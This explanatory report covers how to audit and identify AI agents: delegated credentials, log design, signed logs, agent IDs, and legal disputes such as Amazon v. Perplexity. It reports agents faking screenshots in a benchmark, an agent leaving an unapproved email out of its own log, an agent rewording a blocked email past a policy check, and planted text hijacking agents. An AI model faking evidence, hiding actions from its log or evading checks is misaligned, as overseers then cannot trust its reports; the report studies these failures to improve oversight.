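With the delegated credential, the manager can look up the grant and see that it covered the whole folder, including signed contracts. But he can't see that Dana asked to delete only drafts unless the firm saved her request and put its reference number in the entry. He needs a backup to find out what the contract contained.

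The entry would also look the same if planted text had caused the deletion. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker works through a trusted procurement agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and the firm takes longer to notice.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises customers never to let an agent use a person's credentials or role, because the log then can't show which of them acted. It also warns against sharing one account among several agents. For agents that act for a user, it describes a token that names both the agent and the user, as the delegated entry requires. AWS sells services that issue such tokens, but the advice applies equally to other vendors' services.

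Actions are harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one agent asks another to delete a file, and the server may record only the agent that sent it the command. To trace the deletion, the firm needs a log of who called whom, for what task and with which credential, and one reference number for the whole job. *SARC* (2026) warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides whether the agent chose the action or someone delegated it.

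### Screenshots and structured logs

An agent that works through the screen can leave a series of screenshots that anybody can follow. Dana's manager could see the folder, the highlighted contract and the pointer on the Delete button. But the manager might have to look through thousands of screenshots to find that moment, because they have no "action" field to search. The next screenshot would show that the file was no longer in the window, but not whether the server had kept a copy.

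An API log is much easier to search, but it can omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the data returned. An auditor would know that the agent had looked something up, but not whose records it had seen. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a firm forbids emails to outsiders, for example, a log that leaves out the recipients won't show whether the agent obeyed.

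Logs can also leave out the events around an action. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

Even a log that names every tool an AI system used can misrepresent what the system did. Li and colleagues examined 10,873 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made on WeaveBench, their test of jobs that require both a screen and a command line. Judging by tool names, 33.9% of the calls used the screen. But the model often took screenshots and moved the mouse through shell commands. Counting those calls raised the share to 62.9%, so a log of tool names alone would have missed nearly half of the screen use.

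Neither kind of record necessarily explains why the agent acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. A note that "contract.pdf looks like an old draft" would let Dana's manager find the mistake quickly. But a model's stated reasons can be wrong, so he should check the note before relying on it.

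*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to produce detailed records automatically, whereas Dana doesn't write down every file she opens. But the security agencies warn that agent logs can be enormous and repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything useful in them.

The choice of interface matters less for records than it seems. When an agent clicks Delete in a shared folder, the file server still records the deletion in its own structured log, which the firm can have alongside the screenshots.

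### Work that looks finished

WeaveBench gives some of the best evidence that finished work doesn't show how an agent produced it. Li and colleagues had an AI judge grade GPT-5.5's work on 114 jobs. When the judge saw only the finished files, it passed 61 jobs (53.5%). When it could also inspect how the agent had produced them, it passed 38 (33.3%).

The fuller judge works like this:

1. It breaks each required result into three to eight conditions, such as a list containing at least 100 items.
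2. It opens the files and images and goes through the agent's actions, looking for evidence that the work meets each condition.
3. It gives eight marks from 0 to 1, for such things as correct results, proper use of tools and genuine evidence.
4. It looks for nine known kinds of cheating. One is drawing a fake screenshot with a graphics library, and another is cropping one screenshot into several pieces and presenting them as different views.

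If the judge finds cheating, the score is zero. Otherwise:

score = min(average of the eight marks, mark for correct results)

A job's score is the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't make up for wrong results by working tidily. A job passes at 0.8. To conclude that an agent cheated, the judge must quote the evidence word for word and be at least 85% confident.

Some agents faked screenshots despite clear instructions not to. If they couldn't capture one, they could leave a note saying so and lose only the points for that item.

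The 20-point drop doesn't measure cheating alone, because the fuller judge can also find honest mistakes that don't show in the finished files. The judge was GPT-5.5, so it may have shared blind spots with the model it was grading, although a co-author spot-checked its verdicts. It also checked for tricks the researchers had already seen, so it might have missed new ones. Many of the jobs required screenshots as proof, which gave the agents a reason to fake them that they might not have in an ordinary office.

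Even so, a firm should check what produced a screenshot before accepting it as proof. It is good evidence if software outside the agent's control took it. If Dana's agent attaches an image that reads "Payment sent", someone should still check the bank statement.

### Why a signed log isn't enough

Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". A common answer is to sign the log and link its entries in a hash chain. Each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

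This protects the entries in the log but can't show whether the agent left one out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so nobody who reads only the log can certify that every email had approval.

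A record from another source can distinguish the two histories. In a teaching example from the same paper, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing message has to pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues would leave the fourth email unattributed until another record shows who sent it.

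The paper also cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint that tested this with 28 planted omissions and inventions. A hash chain on the log that the agent's own software kept revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

Records of approval have the same weakness. In the teaching example, the agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email to a press address, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. The confirmation comes from the agent's own software, so it can't show that a person authorised sending the attachment to that address. Even a valid grant can't show that the person understood what they were approving.

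The security agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs and comparing agents' reports with system records. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and making a tamper-evident record of it added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. Finding somewhere to put the check is harder. An online accounting program can record every payment, whether the agent clicks or calls an API, but if an agent deletes files on Dana's own laptop, there may be no outside record.

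The law won't soon settle which records are needed to show who did what. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim about an agent.

### Identifiers for agents

The name "agent-07" identifies an agent well enough inside Dana's firm, but not to a bank or telephone company that deals with agents from thousands of customers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. User accounts don't distinguish between sessions, and API tokens don't identify an agent across services. The new identifier could link to the system's documentation, its past incidents, and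 any agents that it created or that created it.

In one of their examples, a user's agent runs a phone scam by creating several more agents through different AI companies, and each new agent calls victims. If the telephone company stores an identifier with every call, the police can trace the calls back to the first agent and its user.

A scammer could avoid having an identifier by using an AI company that doesn't issue them, or by running a model at home. An attacker could also copy someone else's identifier and get an innocent person blamed, so identifiers would need digital signatures. The paper recommends only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

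Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link doesn't have to be public. They think linking individual mouse clicks to agents is probably infeasible and suggest linking groups of actions instead. This favours machine interfaces, since every API request can carry an identifier.

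These ideas have become more specific since then but remain largely untested. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. A month later, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) described a prototype that uses biometrics to verify the user and cryptography to prove which program ran. That would stop someone from secretly swapping the program, but it would not stop the verified program from following the wrong instructions.

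*AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that bind an agent to its owner under AIMS, a proposed internet standard that was still a draft in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. An agent's log could therefore satisfy the draft without showing where a message went.

### What regulators ask of trading programs

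Financial markets have dealt with a similar problem for years. Exchanges rent trading firms space beside the exchanges' computers, which gives the firms' programs a speed that no human trader could use. Regulators allowed this but imposed extra duties.

The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, requires trading venues to have their members flag orders generated by an algorithm. The flags must also identify the algorithm and the people who initiated the order. Under the accompanying regulation, MiFIR, a firm's transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for carrying it out. The detailed rules require a separate identifier for each set of program code or trading strategy. If a person and an algorithm were both involved in carrying out a trade, the firm must determine which was primarily responsible. High-frequency traders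 must also keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancelled orders.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. Under the rule, a broker with access to an exchange must check orders before they get there and block those that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The rule also covers orders from people, but high-speed automated trading was a major reason for it. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself, so a customer can't switch them off.

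The rule didn't prevent a failure at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, when faulty software sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards, in its first case under the rule. Identifying each program also doesn't prevent programs from reacting to one another, as automated trading algorithms did in the 2010 "flash crash". *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites that crash as a warning about large groups of AI agents.

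The precedent supports giving machines a faster route than people if the machines also identify themselves and pass stricter checks. It applies best to payments, because a program can check a payment's amount and payee just as it can check an order's price and size. The precedent is a poor fit for the Harlow contract, since no simple limit would have shown that the file was worth keeping.

An algorithm's code is also more informative than an agent's name. A trading program follows a strategy that its firm can look up, whereas the same agent can pay one invoice correctly and later delete a contract because somebody worded a request differently. Its record therefore needs to include the request and whatever the agent had read. Trading firms also have licences and compliance staff. Someone who sends an agent to buy a kettle has neither, and the agent may visit a dozen shops with no common format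 for reporting what it did.

### The privacy cost of a full record

A log detailed enough to settle every dispute about Dana's agent would also reveal a lot about Dana. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and any personal data it retrieved, which makes the log a valuable target for thieves. Screenshots are especially risky because they capture whatever else is on the screen. If a message from Dana's doctor pops up while the agent is paying an invoice, a screenshot taken at that moment gives the firm a copy of the message.

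Identifiers create a privacy risk even when each log contains little. Companies could use them to track an agent across sites, as they track people with cookies, and work out who its user is from the times and details of its activity. Governments could force an AI company to reveal the user's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues worry that a loss of anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. For example, an employee who asks an agent how to report fraud at her firm has good reason to keep that question out of the firm's log.

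Firms can reduce these risks by encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who may read the log and for what purpose, and deleting records after a set time. They can also store less data. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the gateway's log contains a hash of each attachment instead of the file itself. An auditor can compare this hash with the one in the grant to confirm that the agent sent the approved file.

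For dealings between strangers, Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The person comparing medicine prices could then stay anonymous to the pharmacies. But many people would want access to the intermediary's list of identities, and somebody would have to decide which requests to grant.

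Deleting records early is also risky, because nobody may notice that the Harlow contract is missing until a dispute with the supplier a year later. Dana's firm could reasonably keep the short entries for several years, and the screenshots and full requests for a few weeks unless someone reports a problem. It should also let Dana see the entries made in her name, because she is the most likely to notice a deletion she never asked for. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers give users a way to inspect what agents did for them.

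## Who decides: the user or the owner of the service

Dana's firm employs her and runs its own accounting program, so it can decide on its own what her agent may do there. The firm has much less say when the agent uses a service that someone else owns. If Dana sends the agent to buy printer toner from an online shop, she may expect it to have the same access she has, because the account and the money are hers. But the shop owns the computers and may want to identify the agent, limit it or turn it away.

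A shop that builds a separate interface for agents can choose what to put in it. The dispute is mostly about agents that use the ordinary website through a customer's account. A US appeals court has ruled in one such case, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser can shop for its users.

### How Comet buys something

Perplexity released the browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant works. If Dana used it to buy toner, the steps would be roughly these:

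1. Dana opens Amazon's site in Comet and tells the Assistant what she wants.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step and send back instructions, such as which product to click on.
4. The Assistant follows them in Dana's browser, which asks Amazon for the next page, and the cycle repeats.

Amazon's servers therefore receive requests only from Dana's computer. If she has signed in, each request carries a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her account to Amazon. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital rights group filed in the case, points out that Chrome and Firefox handle cookies the same way. It adds that Comet stores her password only on her device.

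Browsers normally also send a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use one that would show when the Assistant was active. Smith considers this choice central to the dispute because Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, a year after their dispute began. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* dates the dispute to November 2024, when Amazon objected to an earlier Perplexity shopping feature. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that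 within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

### An order that never took effect

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under the Act. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

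On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought the Assistant needed Amazon's permission, which it didn't have, even though customers had let it into their accounts. As evidence of the $5,000 loss, the judge cited the many hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

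The judge had earlier indicated that the decision was close. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the court paused the order just before it was due to take effect.

### Who "accesses" the shop

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough.

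In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court said that accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded this. So if Perplexity entered Amazon's system, it must have done so through the Assistant.

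The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read as a person or a company. The Assistant is neither. The court called it a tool, however advanced, so a person or company had to be using it to access Amazon's computers. On the evidence before the judges, that user was the customer. Perplexity received her screenshots and sent back instructions, but this alone didn't count as access.

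People who defend treating an AI as its user make the same argument, and in this case it succeeded in court. Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts on its own and that Perplexity's servers direct it. It also quoted Perplexity's boast that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Neither comparison fits well, because Safari doesn't choose what to buy, and a human shopper would be answerable for the purchase.

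Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends within Facebook. The users had agreed to this, but Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop. Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. If the same rule covered Comet, Amazon's refusal would outweigh Dana's permission.

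Smith distinguished the two cases. The court in *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and focused on whether Power had authorization. Its description also implied that Power had reached Facebook's servers, whereas Perplexity's own computers hadn't reached Amazon's. The precedent Perplexity preferred didn't fit perfectly either, because it involved a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to users, while the Assistant actively moves around the site.

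The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule applies to Amazon's civil lawsuit because the same words in the CFAA also define the crime. On Amazon's reading, prosecutors might even charge Dana with helping Perplexity break in, although she only asked for toner. The judges doubted that Congress intended this.

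Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon said the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the court found this harm rather abstract because customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Only one of the security risks in its expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Another company could probably make a stronger case, since planted text still fools many agents.

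Under the decision, a lot depends on where the browser runs. If Dana ordered the same toner with the same clicks through an agent such as ChatGPT's agent mode, whose browser runs on its maker's servers, the maker's computers would be contacting Amazon's. The case would then look much more like *Power Ventures*, though Dana and Amazon would notice little difference. The ruling may also give companies a legal reason to run agents on the user's own computer, where a hijacked agent can often reach more of the user's files.

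### What Amazon can still do

The court wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left Amazon at least three ways to continue.

Amazon could produce new evidence that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself counts as entering the site. It could also bring other claims, such as a tort claim (a claim for damages over a civil wrong). And it can regulate access through its terms of service with customers. The court said in a footnote that its decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to do so.

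The footnote matters most for Dana because she accepted Amazon's terms when she opened her account. If those terms forbid outside agents, Amazon could close her account even though Perplexity has probably broken no hacking law. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr treat enforcement against agents as still possible in their advice to retailers (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

Amazon petitioned the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the Perplexity case. It argued that the panel had failed to defer to the lower court's findings of fact, and that site owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their sites (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

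Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August ruling depended on the companies' descriptions of how Comet works, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

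By then Amazon had also started blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup warning that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses people's passwords from secure storage and can't see them. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

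The Ninth Circuit's decision does not give anyone a right to use an AI agent on Amazon. A shop that can detect an agent can still block it without going to court.

### The argument for the user's choice

Outside groups filed amicus briefs, in which people who aren't parties to a case advise the court. In one, EFF, Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and three other organisations argued that Amazon wanted a veto over the software people use to view its pages. A website with that power could forbid password managers, or the screen readers that blind people depend on. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* adds popup blockers and tools that change text spacing for readers with disabilities to the examples.

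The worry has precedents. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their software changed how Facebook looked to users. Airlines have used the same laws against price comparison sites. An agent that checks the price of toner in twenty shops would help Dana and might cost Amazon a sale.

EFF and Mozilla also pointed out that most of Amazon's pages are public. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit had held that the concept of access without authorization doesn't apply to public web pages, since anyone can open them. EFF and Mozilla argued that a public page doesn't become private because a customer is signed in. This argument works well for browsing, but Dana's agent still needs her account to place the order and pay.

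The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) focuses more on journalists and researchers, who often use automated tools to investigate large websites. ProPublica, for example, wrote software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer, and found that Amazon's ranking of products by price hid the best deals from many shoppers. In a study of racial discrimination on Airbnb, researchers automated their enquiries to hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted. Neither company had an obvious reason to welcome the investigation. In an earlier case, a court compared automated collection to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

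These are strong reasons to keep the CFAA narrow, since it can send people to prison, but weaker reasons to make Amazon serve every agent, because a business can refuse a customer without accusing them of a crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the August ruling "a win for user control". That is fair with respect to hacking law, but Amazon's popup shows how limited that control is in practice.

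### The argument for the owner's choice

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should deal openly with restaurants and let them decline to take part. The comparison fits a company like Perplexity, which runs a service for many people and hopes to make money from it, better than it fits Dana. For her, the agent is more like a friend she has sent to collect dinner, and few restaurants would ask that friend to register first.

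Amazon's point about honesty is stronger. A shop that can't tell agents from people can't apply stricter limits to agents, and will struggle to work out what happened when a customer says she never bought something. If a hijacked agent orders forty toner cartridges, Dana loses money first, but the shop has to handle the returns.

Publishers supported Amazon because their income depends on controlling access to their pages. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 publishers, argued that only a site's owner can authorize access, so a reader with a password can't pass her access on to an AI company. Publishers sell subscriptions, and some earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys the product. They also sell advertisers the attention of human readers, but an agent that fetches an article for its user doesn't look at the advertisements. A single investigation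 can cost a newsroom $300,000 and take six months of a reporter's time.

MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban* notes that both sides say they are protecting journalism. The free speech advocates want to protect reporters who investigate websites, while the news industry wants to protect the companies that pay reporters. Publishers do lose advertising revenue to agents, but that seems a better argument for charging for agents' access than for treating their makers as hackers. A newspaper could sell a subscription that includes the use of an agent, priced to cover the lost advertising.

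Amazon has advertising revenue to protect as well, which EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* puts at $19.8 billion for the second quarter. Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' sites. Its security concerns may still be valid, but these interests give it other reasons to refuse an agent, and outsiders can't easily tell when a refusal has little to do with security.

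### How an agent can prove what it is

A user-agent string is weak evidence, because any program can send any text it likes. The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests. In outline, it works like this:

1. The agent's maker creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a known address on its own website.
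2. When the agent asks a shop for a page, it adds a digital signature made with the private key. The signature covers the shop's address and a time after which it expires.
3. The agent also tells the shop where to find the public key.
4. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds the maker's private key.

An impostor can copy the name of a well-known agent but can't produce its signature. A signature copied from a signed request won't work at a different shop, and it soon expires. The signature identifies the agent's maker and doesn't have to name the user.

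A signature from the company that made the agent proves less than a delegated credential. The shop learns which company made the agent but not whether Dana asked for toner or how much she agreed to spend. Signing also poses a practical problem for a browser like Comet. If Perplexity put its private key in every copy, somebody would soon extract it. If its servers signed each request instead, Perplexity would learn more about where its users go.

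The larger difficulty is that an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule to its robots.txt file against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information from websites. Sites use this file to ask automated visitors to keep out of some or all of their pages. Complying is voluntary, and a site has to know a visitor's name to address it. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse gave no name. Amazon therefore had to rely on its Conditions of Use.

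Currently, a shopping agent that identifies itself is refused, but it may be able to complete the purchase if it disguises itself. Better signatures won't change this, because a shop can't make a disguised agent send one. Exchanges could demand identification from trading firms partly because the firms got fast access to the market in return. Amazon offers a rival company's shopping agent very little for identifying itself. Amazon knows what agents need, since its own cloud business sells a browser for AI agents that can sign requests with Web Bot Auth.

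A shop could encourage agents to identify themselves by giving signed agents fewer "prove you are human" tests or letting them look at more pages per minute. A law that required agents to identify themselves would probably also have to limit the reasons for which shops could refuse them. Otherwise it would help large shops shut out every agent except their own.

### China: consent from both sides

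In December 2025, the phone maker ZTE and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone with an assistant called Doubao. A user could ask it for the cheapest toner, and it would open several shopping apps, read the screens and tap the buttons. ZTE had given it a system permission that ordinary apps can't get.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app, was logging them out. Its owner, Tencent, said that existing security measures might be responsible. ByteDance switched off Doubao's control of WeChat, then restricted Doubao's use in banking and payment apps and in some games. No court had ruled on any of this, but the apps' owners had enough technical power to settle the matter, as Amazon did with Muse.

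Some people in China have since proposed "dual authorisation", under which an agent would need consent from both the user and the app. Chinese courts have applied a similar idea to data. In 2016, a Beijing court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken people's information from the social network Weibo. The court said that a company collecting users' data from another platform needs consent from both the platform and the users.

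Dual authorisation makes sense for a bank, which may have to repay a customer whose agent sends money to a thief. But an app's owner can also be a competitor of the agent's developer. Tencent has its own AI assistant, and a simple dual authorisation rule could let it keep Doubao out without giving a reason. The proposal would do less harm to competition if app owners had to decide function by function. The owner of a shopping app might then let any agent search for toner and compare prices, but require Dana to confirm the payment herself.

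### Europe: the owner has to justify a refusal

The European Union started from a different concern, that a company that controls a phone's operating system will keep the best features for its own assistant. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google has to give other companies free and effective access to the same Android features that its own services use. Google may take measures to protect the system's integrity, but they have to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and Google has to justify them.

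In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should let rival AI assistants use Android features as effectively as its own Gemini does.

The Act requires the owner to justify a refusal. Google can refuse a rival assistant on security grounds if it can show that nothing milder would work. Under dual authorisation, an app's owner could refuse without giving a reason, and the agent's makers would have to complain under some other law. The European approach is harder to run, because officials have to judge technical claims about security from a company that knows far more about Android than they do. It could also give more companies' assistants the deep access to a phone that Whittaker considers dangerous even when only one has it.

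The European rule also wouldn't have solved Doubao's problem. Doubao already had the phone maker's cooperation, but apps blocked it. The rule requires Google, as the maker of Android, to share the operating system's features, so it doesn't oblige a shop or a bank to accept the customer's preferred assistant. Dana could have the right to choose the assistant on her phone and still find that the shop's app won't let it order the toner.
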